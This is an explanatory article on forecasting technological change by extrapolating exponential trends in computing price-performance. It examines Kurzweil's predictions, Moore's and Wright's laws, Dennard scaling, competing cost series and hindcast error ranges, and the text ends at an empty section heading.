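# Extrapolating exponential growth in computing to forecast AI, robotics, manufacturing and biotechnology

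## The argument from cheaper computing and the terms it uses

The price of a calculation has fallen exponentially for more than a century, through several generations of machines. Some forecasters project this fall forward, infer that artificial intelligence (AI), robots, digital manufacturing and biotechnology will improve at a similar pace, and date the social changes they expect to follow. The best known is the American inventor and author Ray Kurzweil. He has predicted since 1999 that AI will match human abilities by 2029, and since 2005 that people will merge with their machines around 2045, an event he calls the Singularity. He repeats both dates in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024).

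The term "Singularity" has since spread from futurists to executives. Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, reports that Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic all say the Singularity has already begun. Clark, at least, means only that AI is speeding up science to a pace that people will struggle to follow. Kurzweil's Singularity includes humans merging with machines, which has not happened.

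### Doublings and how to plot them

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by the same percentage in each period. Its doubling time, the time it takes to double, stays the same however large the quantity gets. Forecasts about computing usually track price-performance, which is how much output one unit of money buys, such as calculations per second per inflation-adjusted dollar.

Suppose that $1,000 buys 100 units of computing today and that this amount doubles every two years, which is growth of about 41 percent a year. The same money buys 3,200 units in ten years and 102,400 in twenty. On an ordinary graph of all twenty years, the first decade looks almost flat. On a logarithmic scale, each equal step up the axis multiplies the quantity by the same factor, usually ten. Every doubling therefore takes up the same height, and the growth appears as a straight line, which forecasters extend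 to predict later values.

*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) uses the growth of the internet to show how a linear graph misleads. In the 1980s the internet grew from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes in two years. Hardly anyone noticed until a decade later, when it grew from 20 million to 80 million, also in two years. Both were fourfold gains, so they look identical on a logarithmic scale.

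The time to reach a target equals the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings. A thousandfold gain takes ten doublings, so it takes 20 years if the doubling time is two years and 30 if it is three. Misjudging the target by a factor of two moves the date by only one doubling time. The forecast date therefore depends strongly on the growth rate and only weakly on how much computing the task needs.

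### What Moore observed

Moore's law began as an observation about manufacturing cost. An integrated circuit is a set of electronic components made together on one piece of semiconductor. Gordon Moore, who ran the research laboratories of Fairchild Semiconductor, pointed out in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965) that packing in more components spreads the cost of the chip and its package over more of them, until defects spoil so many chips that the cost per component rises again. In 1965, the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip. Moore expected that number to reach about 1,000 by 1970, at a tenth of the cost per component, and 65,000 by 1975, assuming it kept doubling roughly every year. He saw no reason for the rate to change much for at least ten years, though he called the longer term "a bit more uncertain."

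The same article mentions home computers, automatic controls for cars and portable personal communications equipment. Moore gave dates for the component counts but not for these products.

Ten years later, in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) broke down the growth in chip complexity since 1959, about 65,000-fold, into its causes. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for about 32, or 640 together. He attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to what he called circuit and device cleverness, mostly ways of wasting less of the chip's surface. He expected chips to keep getting larger and lines finer at the same rate, but he expected only one more factor of four from cleverness. He therefore lowered his forecast to a doubling about every two years by the end of the decade. The Computer History Museum's *1965* adds that his newer data also contained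 more microprocessors, which packed components less densely than memory chips did.

Moore changed the slope because he knew what the slope was made of, and few later extrapolators have had that advantage.

In its narrow, revised sense, Moore's law is the doubling of transistors per chip about every two years. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a book chapter critical of Kurzweil, the other common figure, 18 months, comes from observers who calculated what the trend implied for the speed of the fastest chips. The working paper *Progress of computing* (2023) gives the range as 18 to 24 months and notes a widespread view that physical limits are slowing the trend. People also speak loosely of a Moore's law for solar panels or genomes, meaning that some cost falls exponentially with time. "Generalized Moore's law" is the better name for this looser idea.

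### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil argues that information technologies improve exponentially, even as one underlying technology replaces another, and that the rate itself rises. He calls this the law of accelerating returns. In its broadest form, the law covers all of evolution, from the first cells to the World Wide Web, but the evidence for this version is poor. It consists of lists of milestones that get closer together toward the present, and *Machines of Loving Grace* objects that any such list will show this pattern because people remember recent events in more detail than remote ones. The computing version is far stronger because it relies on the speeds and prices of machines, which can be measured without judging which milestones matter most.

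Kurzweil begins by measuring computation per dollar instead of counting transistors, because computation is what buyers want. As a speaker puts it in STVP's *Ray Kurzweil's Optimistic Prognosis for Technology* (2024), "nobody buys transistors." He plotted calculations per second per $1,000 for 49 machines across the twentieth century, from the electromechanical tabulators of the early US censuses through relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors to integrated circuits. This price-performance rose throughout, doubling every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from then until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. On this reading, Moore's law describes only integrated circuits, the fifth technology in a trend that was already decades old.

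He attributes this growth to feedback, since engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's. His mathematical model, which he took up again in the *Singularity is Near Appendix*, has three variables: the power of computing per unit of cost (V), the world's knowledge of how to build computers (W) and time (t). He assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, V = aW, and that knowledge accumulates in proportion to the computing power available, dW/dt = bV. Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = abW. Knowledge therefore grows in proportion to the existing stock, which makes its growth exponential, with a doubling time of 0.69/(ab). He then adds spending on computers to the model. If spending also grows exponentially, the growth rate itself rises, and the line on the logarithmic graph bends upward.

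The derivation is sound, but it depends heavily on b, the amount of new knowledge that a given amount of computing produces, which the model holds constant. If each discovery makes the next one harder, b falls and the acceleration may never come. *Machines of Loving Grace* cites a 2020 study by economists at Stanford and MIT, which estimated that keeping up the growth behind Moore's law had become about 18 times harder than it was in 1971. Kurzweil can answer that spending rose, as his second model assumes, and that the doublings continued.

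Kurzweil agrees with critics that nothing grows exponentially forever. Each computing technology follows an S-curve, which is growth that looks exponential at first, slows, and levels off at a ceiling. In 2001 he expected Moore's law to end by 2019. But he argues that as one technology approaches its ceiling, another takes over, so that a chain of S-curves adds up to one long exponential. To refute him, a critic has to show that no successor will arrive in time, not just that silicon has limits. However, the history of computing includes only four such transitions, which is a small number from which to infer a law.

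Kurzweil's own later figures weaken his claim that the rate of growth itself rises. In a 2024 book he wrote that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005. That is between 13 and 14 doublings in some 18 years, or one about every sixteen months, the same doubling time he gives elsewhere in the book. This growth is very fast, but slower than the yearly doubling he reported in 2001. *Super-exponential versus exponential growth in compute price*, a forum post that defends Kurzweil's curve, acknowledges other analysts' recent estimates of two to three years per doubling. Which estimate is right depends on what one counts as computing. Over twenty years, a sixteen-month doubling time yields a gain of about 33,000-fold, and a three-year doubling time about 100-fold.

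To turn the curve into a date, Kurzweil needed an estimate of the brain's computing capacity. In 2001 he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which comes to 20 million billion calculations per second. His curve reached that level, for $1,000, around 2023. A tenfold error in the brain estimate, which many critics have attacked, would shift the date by only a little over three years if price-performance doubles yearly. The bigger gap in the argument, which Kurzweil acknowledged, is that hardware as powerful as a brain is necessary but not sufficient for human-level AI.

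### Carrying the pace over to other fields

Cheaper computing does not by itself cure diseases or build houses, so the forecasts also rely on the carry-over claim, which is that a field improves at the pace of computing once it depends on information technology.

Kurzweil sometimes extends exponential growth to other fields by classifying them as information technologies. In *Expect exponential progress*, published in The Christian Science Monitor, he writes that nanotechnology is an information technology and therefore obeys the law of accelerating returns. His favorite example is the Human Genome Project. Halfway through, researchers had collected 1 percent of the genome, which sounded like failure, but the amount of data was doubling every year, and seven doublings turn 1 percent into more than 100 percent. In principle, such a claim is easy to check by measuring how fast prices or output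 have changed in the field's own records.

More recently, Kurzweil has based his argument on AI's use as a tool. Econlib's *Ray Kurzweil on How AI Will Transform Energy, Manufacturing, and Medicine* quotes his 2024 essay in *The Economist*, which says AI is about to move from transforming the digital world to transforming the physical one. The economics blogger who quotes it thinks he makes his case well but is probably wrong about medicine. In Next Big Idea Club's *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, Kurzweil offers AlphaFold 2 as evidence. Scientists had worked out the shapes of about 170,000 proteins by 2022, and this DeepMind system then predicted the shapes of over 200 million. He expects simulated "digital trials" to replace trials on human patients, as MIT News' *Ray Kurzweil reinforces his optimism in tech progress* reports. According to Hopewell (2026), in *Legendary futurist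 predicts the 'end of ageing'*, he also says that aging could become reversible within about a decade. A price series cannot settle these claims, because they depend on whether the step that AI speeds up was the slow one.

Neil Gershenfeld, an MIT physicist, advocates digital fabrication, which uses machines such as 3D printers to turn a computer file into an object. He and his two brothers wrote *Designing Reality* (2017), and its publisher, Perseus Books, presents fabrication as a third digital revolution after computing and communication. One of the brothers told Knowledge at Wharton that they followed Moore's method of observing a doubling and projecting it forward. Neil looked back over ten years and saw that digital fabrication was doubling too, and the brothers project that trend forward by as much as forty years, to a potential billionfold gain. That gain would take thirty doublings,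 which is a lot to project from ten years of data.

Azeem Azhar, a British writer and investor, applies the claim most broadly and states it most cautiously. He names four general-purpose technologies, meaning ones with uses throughout the economy: computing and AI, biology, renewable energy, and additive manufacturing (3D printing). Azhar (2021), in *The Exponential Age*, gives annual rates for several of them. The doubling times and ten-year gains below are calculated from his rates.

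| Technology | Annual improvement | Doubling time | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing (Moore's law) | 50–60% | 1.5–1.7 years | 58- to 110-fold |
| 3D printing, by process | 17–35% | 2.3–4.4 years | 5- to 20-fold |
| Battery packs | 20% fall in price | 3.1 years | 9-fold |
| Solar modules | 12.6% | 5.8 years | 3-fold |

All the technologies in the table improve exponentially, but none of the others matches computing's pace. Calling solar power "an exponential technology" therefore doesn't justify forecasting a hundredfold gain by the end of the decade. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Azeem Azhar* (2022) records a talk in which Azhar uses the term for anything that improves by 10 percent or more a year for decades, a definition that includes rates much slower than computing's. He credits the improvement to learning through production (the effect behind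 Wright's law, which ties cost to cumulative output), to common standards, and to networks of trade, finance and information. He also denies that technology determines what society does with it. Institutions adapt slowly, and he calls the resulting gap between them and the technology the "exponential gap."

### Five links

Put together, the argument has five links:

1. *Computing keeps getting cheaper.* A dollar buys exponentially more of the kind of calculation that matters for the forecast.
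2. *The trend can be projected.* Past data fix the future rate closely enough to be useful, and no ceiling gets in the way before the target date.
3. *Cheaper computing yields more capable AI.* Extra calculations turn into extra ability, at a rate somebody can estimate.
4. *Other fields inherit the pace.* Robots, factories and laboratories speed up along with the computers inside them.
5. *Capability turns into effects on a predictable date.* Firms, regulators and households take up what the technology makes possible, and do so on schedule.

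Each of the five links sounds reasonable, but a dated forecast needs all of them to hold. A forecaster might announce in 2026 that the cost of building a house will halve by 2036, because computing will be a hundred times cheaper and will bring capable construction robots with it. If she is 90 percent sure of each link, given that the earlier ones hold, she should be 59 percent sure of the whole forecast (0.9 to the fifth power). At 80 percent per link, the figure is 33 percent. If she trusts the early links more than the late ones, and gives them 95, 90, 85, 60 and 50 percent, it is 22 percent. To be 90 percent sure of her date, she would have to be about 98 percent sure of every link.

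Multiplying the five numbers can understate how likely the event is, because the product gives only the chance that it happens by this particular route. Builders might save money with prefabricated walls instead, and AI might improve through bigger budgets and better algorithms even if chips stopped getting cheaper. The product is therefore a reason to distrust the argument, but not a fair estimate of the event's likelihood. A link can also come true later than forecast. If three of the five are each delayed by two years, one after another, 2036 becomes 2042. The forecast would then be right about the direction but still useless to someone who took out a ten-year loan relying on it.

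Four camps disagree about these links. Accelerating-returns forecasters accept all of them, and the venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson, in *The Moore's Law Update* (2024), even calls Moore's law the reason for economic growth. Statistical forecasters work from measured series, like those in AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing*, and want an error range for any trend line before they extend it. S-curve critics expect every exponential to flatten, and *Machines of Loving Grace* describes a curve that researchers fitted to world population in 1960, which reached infinity on November 13, 2026, although the real growth rate had peaked by 1963. Economists who stress bottlenecks look for the step that does not speed up, since designing a drug in an afternoon does not shorten six years of testing.

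## Choosing what to measure in computing

The argument begins with the claim that a dollar buys exponentially more computing, which can look strong on one measure and weak on another, even for the same chips. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, launched its P100 in 2016 and its GB300 in 2025. By Nvidia's count, the P100 has 15.3 billion transistors and the GB300 has 208 billion, almost 14 times as many. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI, puts the GB300's price at about 5.5 times the P100's after inflation and its performance at roughly 200 times. A dollar therefore bought about 37 times as much calculation in 2025 as in 2016, but only about two and a half times as many transistors. Calculation per dollar grew 49 percent a year, and transistors per dollar grew 11 percent. Another decade at these rates would multiply calculation per dollar by 54 and transistors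 per dollar by less than three.

### Transistors and what they cost

Moore's law measures transistor count, which has kept close to the law's schedule over long periods. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971 and its Pentium 4 had 42 million in November 2000, according to *Accounting for Growth in the Information Age*. That is one doubling about every two years. Going from the Pentium 4 to the GB300 gives the same doubling time for the next 25 years, but this comparison is generous because the GB300 consists of two large pieces of silicon that Nvidia joins together and sells as one chip.

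Growth looks much less regular over shorter periods. In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), Ilkka Tuomi fitted separate trends to successive families of Intel processors. Transistor counts doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, about every 33 months after the 80386 appeared in the 1980s, and only every 54 months from the Pentium to the Pentium II. Some of the later jumps came from moving memory onto the processor. In June 1998, for example, Intel sold a 300-megahertz Celeron with 7.5 million transistors. A few months later it sold another 300-megahertz Celeron with 19 million, and the extra transistors were memory.

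Moore originally wrote about cost per transistor. Memory chips give the cleanest history of it because they consist of the same small circuit repeated many times. In a government price index that Tuomi cites, memory prices fell by 41 percent a year in the late 1970s, 37 percent in the early 1980s, and about 19 percent from 1986 to 1996. Judging by the two Nvidia chips, the price per transistor has fallen by about 10 percent a year since 2016. The buyer's price includes the memory packaged with the chip and Nvidia's profit, so the manufacturing cost may have changed at a different rate. Still, a forecaster who assumes that transistors get cheaper as fast as their numbers grow will be far too optimistic.

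### Clock speed and heat

A processor works in steps, and its clock speed is the number of steps per second. In the figures Tuomi used, the clock speed of desktop computers rose about fourfold in the first decade after 1976, then almost tenfold between 1986 and 1995, and faster still in the late 1990s. Intel's Pentium 4 reached 3.8 gigahertz (billions of steps per second) in late 2004. In 2025 the fastest desktop processors peaked at around 6 gigahertz, so the top speed grew by only about 2 percent a year over two decades.

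The earlier growth depended on a relationship that Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM described in 1974. If engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor to 0.7 of its old length and lower its voltage by the same factor, each transistor takes up half the area (0.7 × 0.7), so twice as many fit on the chip. Each also switches in 0.7 of the time, so the clock can run about 1.4 times as fast. The power a transistor uses is proportional to its capacitance (how much charge it holds per volt), times the square of the voltage, times the clock speed. Capacitance falls to 0.7 of its old value, the square of the voltage falls to 0.49, and the clock speed rises to 1.4, so each transistor uses about half the power. Twice as many transistors therefore give off about the same heat as before. For about thirty years, this let chipmakers add transistors and raise the clock speed together without making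 the chip hotter.

Dennard scaling ended because the voltage stopped falling. A transistor never shuts off the current completely, and the leakage grows exponentially as designers lower the voltage at which it switches on. At around one volt, the leakage wasted too much power for designers to go much lower. With the voltage fixed, the same multiplication gives 0.7 × 1 × 1.4, or about 1. Each smaller, faster transistor therefore uses as much power as the old one, and a chip with twice as many gives off twice the heat. A 100-watt chip would have become a 400-watt chip after two generations, with no more surface to cool. Cooling and packaging costs had by then set a practical limit of about 120 watts, so designers kept clock speeds almost constant and used the extra transistors for more processor cores, which work side by side. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton,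 2023) dates the break to around 2004.

The industry's experts did not foresee that clock speeds would level off. Their joint forecast, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, was accurate at first. Design & Reuse (2001) reported that the 1999 edition had projected 2.1 gigahertz for 2001, which chipmakers were then reaching, and 3.5 gigahertz for 2004. But the 2001 edition, whose figures Kahng (2002) reproduces, projected 11.5 gigahertz for 2010, 19.3 for 2013 and 28.8 for 2016. Ordinary desktop processors in 2016 ran at around 4 gigahertz, about a seventh of the forecast. By 2007 the roadmap allowed for clock speed gains of at most 25 percent per chip generation.

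Kurzweil also used these projections as evidence. *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic*, the source note for a chart in his 2005 book, cites a study of computer prices for the figures up to 1999 and the roadmap for those from 2001 to 2016. More than a decade of the chart's exponential curve was therefore a forecast that turned out to be wrong.

Clock speed was a poor measure even while it was rising. The processor in the first IBM PC needed about 12 clock steps for each instruction. Tuomi notes that by 2002 a processor could carry out three or more instructions in a single step, a gain of at least 36-fold that is not reflected in clock speed.

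### What a dollar buys

Price-performance avoids these difficulties because it doesn't depend on how the machine works. The longest careful series is in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus 2007), which collected prices and speeds for 253 devices, from early mechanical calculators to the personal computers of 2006. Its unit is the speed of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80. No single test suits both an adding machine and a modern PC, so Nordhaus linked a series of tests, from addition times to suites of demanding programs. The price of a given computing speed fell by a factor of about seven trillion.

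A chain this long could easily accumulate errors, so Nordhaus checked it by having a 1.7-gigahertz Dell computer perform 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions. Measured directly, the computer was 470 billion times as fast as manual calculation. His chained index gave 410 billion, which is very close for a comparison spanning more than a century.

Nordhaus also found a sharp break in the trend around 1944. Before then, any fall in the price of computing was statistically indistinguishable from zero, whereas Kurzweil's curve implies a gain of about 10,000-fold between 1910 and 1950. The two agree much better after the war. On Nordhaus's figures, computing per dollar doubled about every 1.9 years between 1945 and 1980 and about every 1.1 years after that, so growth did speed up, although it slowed sharply between 1975 and 1985.

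The fall in the price of computing then slowed. In 2017 the research project AI Impacts checked whether computing was still getting tenfold cheaper about every four years, as AI forecasts commonly assumed. Grace (2017), in *Price performance Moore's Law seems slow*, reported that a tenfold gain now took around twelve years. She used the theoretical speeds of graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many calculations at once, and a collection of benchmark scores. She acknowledged that the data were poor and called the work "this cursed investigation." Conflicting records hardly matter on a graph covering fifteen powers of ten, but they can obscure a few years of progress.

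Coyle and Hampton later reached a similar figure for GPUs using a different method. They also found that central processing units (CPUs) had almost stopped getting cheaper. The table below converts the main estimates to ordinary annual growth.

| Source and type of computing | Period | Annual growth in computing per dollar | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus, all machines | 1945–1980 | 45% | 1.9 years |
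| Nordhaus, all machines | 1980–2006 | 90% | 1.1 years |
| Coyle and Hampton, CPUs | 2000–2005 | 57% | 1.5 years |
| Coyle and Hampton, CPUs | 2005–2015 | 23% | 3.4 years |
| Coyle and Hampton, CPUs | 2015–2022 | 3% | 21 years |
| Coyle and Hampton, GPUs | 2006–2015 | 39% | 2.1 years |
| Coyle and Hampton, GPUs | 2015–2022 | 21% | 3.7 years |
| Grace, GPUs and benchmark scores | about 2011–2017 | 21% | 3.6 years |
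| Epoch AI, AI chips | 2023–2025 | 49% | 1.7 years |

The conversion matters because the original percentages are logarithmic. Nordhaus used natural logarithms, while Coyle and Hampton used base 10, in which a tenfold change counts as 100 percent. Their GPU figure of about "8 percent per year" since 2015 is therefore a gain of 21 percent a year. A forecaster who read it as an ordinary percentage would expect performance to double in nine years instead of under four.

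Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November 2026, retains the 49 percent estimate, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. Epoch AI calculates computing per dollar by dividing the combined performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by the money buyers spent on them. This measure grew by only 6 percent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300.

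The price in such a measure depends on who is buying. Google's TPU v6e delivers about two and a half times the average performance per dollar, but Epoch AI uses the price Google pays its manufacturing partners, whereas Nvidia's prices include a large profit margin. If competition reduced that margin, computing per dollar would jump without better engineering. Epoch AI also takes performance from specification sheets, and real programs often achieve much less.

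The rebound since 2023 does not show that Grace was mistaken. AI chips devote much of their area to multiplying tables of numbers, the main operation in neural networks. Epoch AI counts that work in full, whereas Coyle and Hampton counted single-precision arithmetic, which is more general. An AI laboratory and an engineering firm running simulations could therefore disagree about whether progress was slowing, even if both reported their experience accurately.

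### Tuomi against Kurzweil

Tuomi had taken this kind of disagreement much further in 2002. He wrote that Moore's law "never was valid," even though people kept asking when it would end. He examined transistor counts, instructions per second, clock speeds and the quality-adjusted prices of personal computers, and concluded that semiconductors had not followed an exponential trend. Kurzweil replied in 2003. His case rests on price-performance across successive technologies, whereas Tuomi looked mostly at Intel chips and the PCs that contained them.

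Tuomi was right that the popular version of Moore's law, in which transistor counts double every 18 months, is wrong. At that rate from 1971, the Pentium 4 of 2000 would have had nearly 1.5 billion transistors, not 42 million. He was also right that people switched between transistor counts, speed and cost as if they were the same measure. Intel's processors, for example, got no faster in instructions per second for about three and a half years after 1982.

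His larger claim is much weaker, and his own numbers undermine it. Doubling every two years from 1971 gives about 52 million transistors in 2000, which is within 25% of the actual number after growth of more than 18,000-fold. The curve would have been an excellent guide to the next thirty years, but it is a bad guide to the next three because the doubling time varied between 22 and 54 months.

Tuomi also makes an arithmetic error about prices. He reports that quality-adjusted desktop prices fell by 41 percent a year between 1994 and 1999, and he converts this to a halving every 24 months, which is the doubling time of something that grows by 41 percent a year. A price that falls by 41 percent a year is at 59 percent of its original level after one year and 35 percent after two, so it halves in about 16 months. The 18-month rule that he rejected therefore held in the late 1990s, though not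 before 1989, when prices fell by only 18 percent a year. His warning that the methods disagree is better supported. For the late 1990s, some of them showed PC prices rising and others showed them falling by more than 30 percent a year.

Kurzweil has the stronger case on price-performance for the second half of the twentieth century. Nordhaus's independent series confirms that computing per dollar grew exponentially across vacuum tubes, transistors and microprocessors, and faster after 1980 than before, but it does not support the prewar part of the curve. Tuomi predicted that Moore's law would become an increasingly misleading guide, and clock speeds stalled two years later. Heat caused the stall, however, rather than customers' demand for chips, where Tuomi had expected the trouble to arise.

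### Two projections from one record

A long forecast depends heavily on whether growth is exponential or faster than exponential. Nordhaus's sixty-year postwar series can reasonably be read either way. If a forecaster in 2006 fits a single exponential to the whole series, she gets average growth of about 62 percent a year and projects a gain of about 130-fold over the next ten years. If she instead notices that growth rose from 45 percent a year before 1980 to 90 percent after it, and assumes it will keep rising at the same pace, growth passes 110 percent in 2006 and reaches about 130 percent in 2016, for a projected gain of about 3,000-fold.

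The straight line and the rising curve were also both far too high. Coyle and Hampton estimate that CPU performance per dollar rose about eightfold in the decade from 2005, and their rate for GPUs works out to about 27-fold in ten years. The comparison is rough, because Nordhaus priced whole computers and Coyle and Hampton priced chips. But the straight line was too high by a factor of about five even for GPUs, and the rising curve by a factor of more than a hundred.

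The forum post defending Kurzweil's curve described the same choice in 2023. Ordinary exponential growth would make computing about 10 times cheaper by 2030, and the faster curve would make it roughly 1,000 times cheaper. Epoch AI's data show that performance per dollar rose about 2.5-fold between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, almost exactly the pace needed for a tenfold gain in seven years. The faster curve would have required a nearly eightfold rise, even if its initial doubling time of 0.93 years had not shortened as expected.

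The post's defense is Kurzweil's chain of S-curves, in which the next technology returns growth to the long-term trend. That could still happen before 2030, but a forecaster in 2006 could have said the same. She would have been right that a new technology was coming, since GPUs took over much of the work from CPUs and improved faster, but they did not return computing to the trend.

### The cost of a finished task

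People buy calculations to complete tasks, so hardware performance is only part of what matters. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) tracks the price-performance of the GPUs used in major AI systems, but notes that better software often brings large speedups too. A forecaster can account for both by tracking the price of completing a fixed task.

For AI, that price has fallen much faster than the price of chips. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) compiles past and current prices for running language models on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, so the amount of such work a dollar buys doubled every four or five months. Epoch AI found that the price per token (the small chunk of text by which AI companies bill) fell more than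 tenfold at equal performance between April 2023 and March 2025. If chips contribute about 1.5-fold a year, the remaining three- to sevenfold improvement probably comes from more efficient models and stronger competition between sellers.

Software can also offset gains in hardware. Tuomi quotes Moore comparing his old 60-megahertz computer, which ran Windows 3.1, with a newer 196-megahertz one running Windows 95. On the newer machine, Moore said, "a lot of things take longer than they used to." An extrapolation from chip prices would have overestimated progress for an office worker in the 1990s, though it would have badly underestimated progress for someone buying answers from a language model in 2025.

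The price of a fixed task is also a limited measure because it covers only work that AI can already do. Gundlach and colleagues point out that much of the recent progress on hard tests came from using more expensive models. Forecasters therefore can't tell from a rapid fall in the price of existing abilities when a new ability will arrive or what it will cost at first.

### Testing a measure before projecting it

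A measure needs a unit that stays the same across the whole graph. "Transistors per chip" becomes doubtful once manufacturers join several pieces of silicon and call the result a chip. "Operations per second" is worse, because Nvidia's H100, for example, performs twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, and switching from 16-bit to 8-bit partway along a graph adds a false doubling. Epoch AI guards against this by multiplying the number of operations by the number of bits in each.

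The measure should also have no built-in ceiling before the target date. Heat limited clock speed, and the experts who projected 28.8 gigahertz did not foresee this limit. Test scores cannot exceed 100 percent, so a model's score can flatten while its abilities keep growing. The price of computing has no such arithmetical limit, though the technologies behind it may reach physical ones.

A measure of progress in computing has to account for quality as well as price. The median price of a desktop computer roughly doubled between 1976 and 1990 and had returned to about its 1978 level by 1999. Judged by price alone, computers would appear to have made no progress over those two decades. Nordhaus thought the ideal measure would be an index of everything people do with computers, weighted by what each use is worth to them, but he judged that the data for it did not exist. The tests he used instead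 probably understate progress, because each era's test includes only tasks that the machines of the time could perform.

Last, the measure should be close to the thing being forecast. A company planning to train AI models can use the price-performance of AI chips. A robot that must finish one calculation before it can take its next step depends more on how quickly a processor completes a single task. Coyle and Hampton estimate that the cost of this speed, for floating-point arithmetic, rose by about 15 percent a year between 2015 and 2022. Closer measures usually have shorter histories. The price of reaching a given score on an AI test is close to what customers pay for, but this measure has existed for only a few years, while the series that goes back to the nineteenth century uses a clerk adding five-digit numbers as its unit.

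## Fitting a trend and giving it an error range

A forecaster who has a measure with a long, consistent record can fit a line to it and extend the line, but she also needs to know how far the real cost is likely to stray from that line. Since about 2010, researchers at the Santa Fe Institute and Oxford have estimated this by making thousands of forecasts from old data and checking them against what happened next. Most of these forecasts were for technologies that have little to do with computing.

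### Moore's law, Wright's law and Sahal's result

Two formulas dominate the forecasting of costs. Under generalized Moore's law, the cost of a technology depends only on the date:

y = B × e^(−mt)

Here y is the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit, B is the starting cost, t is time in years and m is the rate of decline. If m is 0.10, the cost falls by almost 10 percent a year and halves about every seven years.

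Wright's law goes back to Theodore Wright's 1936 study of airplane manufacturing and depends on experience instead of time:

y = B × x^(−w)

In this formula, x is cumulative production (all the units made so far), B is the cost of the first unit, and w measures how strongly costs respond to experience. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). If w is 0.33, costs fall by about 20 percent with every doubling, as early studies often reported.

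In 1979 Sahal showed that Moore's formula and Wright's law coincide when production grows exponentially. Suppose cumulative production follows x = x₀ × e^(gt), where x₀ is the starting amount and g is the growth rate. Then t = ln(x/x₀)/g. Substituting this into Moore's formula gives y = B × (x/x₀)^(−m/g), which is Wright's law with w = m/g.

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimated all three numbers separately for 51 technologies. For solar panels, m was 0.121 and g was 0.318, so Sahal's formula gives a w of 0.38. Their direct estimate was also 0.38, equivalent to a 23 percent fall in cost per doubling.

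The formula, rearranged as m = w × g, also helps explain why computing improved so quickly. Each doubling of cumulative production cut the cost of transistors by about 45 percent, and production doubled every 1.2 years, compared with every 2.2 years for solar modules. If transistor production had grown only as fast as solar production, Wright's law implies that transistor costs would have fallen by about 24 percent a year instead of 39 percent. Computing therefore improved quickly in good part because customers kept finding uses for far more transistors.

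That calculation assumes that production drives costs down, which Lafond and colleagues say nobody has established. Lower prices also attract buyers, so falling costs can increase production. They cite work by Christopher Magee of MIT and colleagues on fields where costs fell exponentially even though experience, measured by annual patent output, did not grow exponentially. The direction of causation matters most when production changes pace. If sales of a product level off, its cost keeps falling at the old rate under Moore's law but falls more slowly under Wright's law. A government that subsidizes production to make a technology cheaper is assuming that Wright's law holds.

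McNerney, Farmer and Trancik warn in *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) that neither formula is likely to hold through a big enough change in the technology itself. Kurzweil's argument depends on the trend holding through such changes, since his curve covers five different kinds of machine.

### Hindcasts of 62 technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues ran the first large test of these formulas in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013). They collected cost and production figures for 62 technologies, including chemicals, energy and computer hardware, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. They then used hindcasting, which means testing a forecasting method on past data. For each year in a record, they fitted a formula only to the earlier data, forecast the later years and measured the errors.

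Nagy and colleagues tried six formulas: Moore's law, Wright's law, a version of Wright's law with a one-year delay, Goddard's law, and two combinations. Goddard's law uses annual production, so it reflects economies of scale. One of the combinations, proposed by Nordhaus, included both time and cumulative production. It fitted past data well, but its forecasts had large, erratic errors, so they left it out of the final comparison. A close fit to past data is poor evidence that a formula will forecast well, especially if the formula has many adjustable parameters.

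Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Even this small lead is somewhat overstated, because the hindcasts used actual later production figures, which a real forecaster would have to predict. Lafond and colleagues also used actual production figures and again found Wright's law only slightly ahead. Forecast errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas, and beer, sodium, cane sugar and aluminum were among the easiest to forecast.

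Nagy and colleagues model the square root of the logarithmic error as a + b × (years ahead), with a between 0.16 and 0.19 and b between 0.024 and 0.028. The logarithms are to base 10, since they give 10^0.5 as an example of a threefold error. They write that the square root of the error grows by about 2.5 percent a year, which is easy to misread as an error of 25 percent after ten years.

At the midpoints of both ranges, the square root of the error after ten years is 0.175 + 0.26, or 0.435. Its square is 0.19, and 10^0.19 is about 1.5, so a typical ten-year forecast is too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5. The same steps give a factor of about 3 for twenty years. Treating the error as a natural logarithm would give factors of 1.2 and 1.6, which are far too low. For a product whose cost falls by 5 percent a year, the typical error after twenty years is as large as the whole expected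 improvement.

Nagy and colleagues also asked whether information technology is a special case. They found that costs fell roughly exponentially for many technologies, including beer and offshore gas pipelines, so computing differed in its rate of improvement but not in the shape of its curve. Their data therefore only partly support Bill Gates, whom they quote as calling exponential improvement rare and saying that "we've all been spoiled and deeply confused by the IT model." They add that improvement in information technology has sped up over longer periods than their records cover, which agrees with Nordhaus's finding that computing improved faster after 1980.

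### An error range for a single forecast

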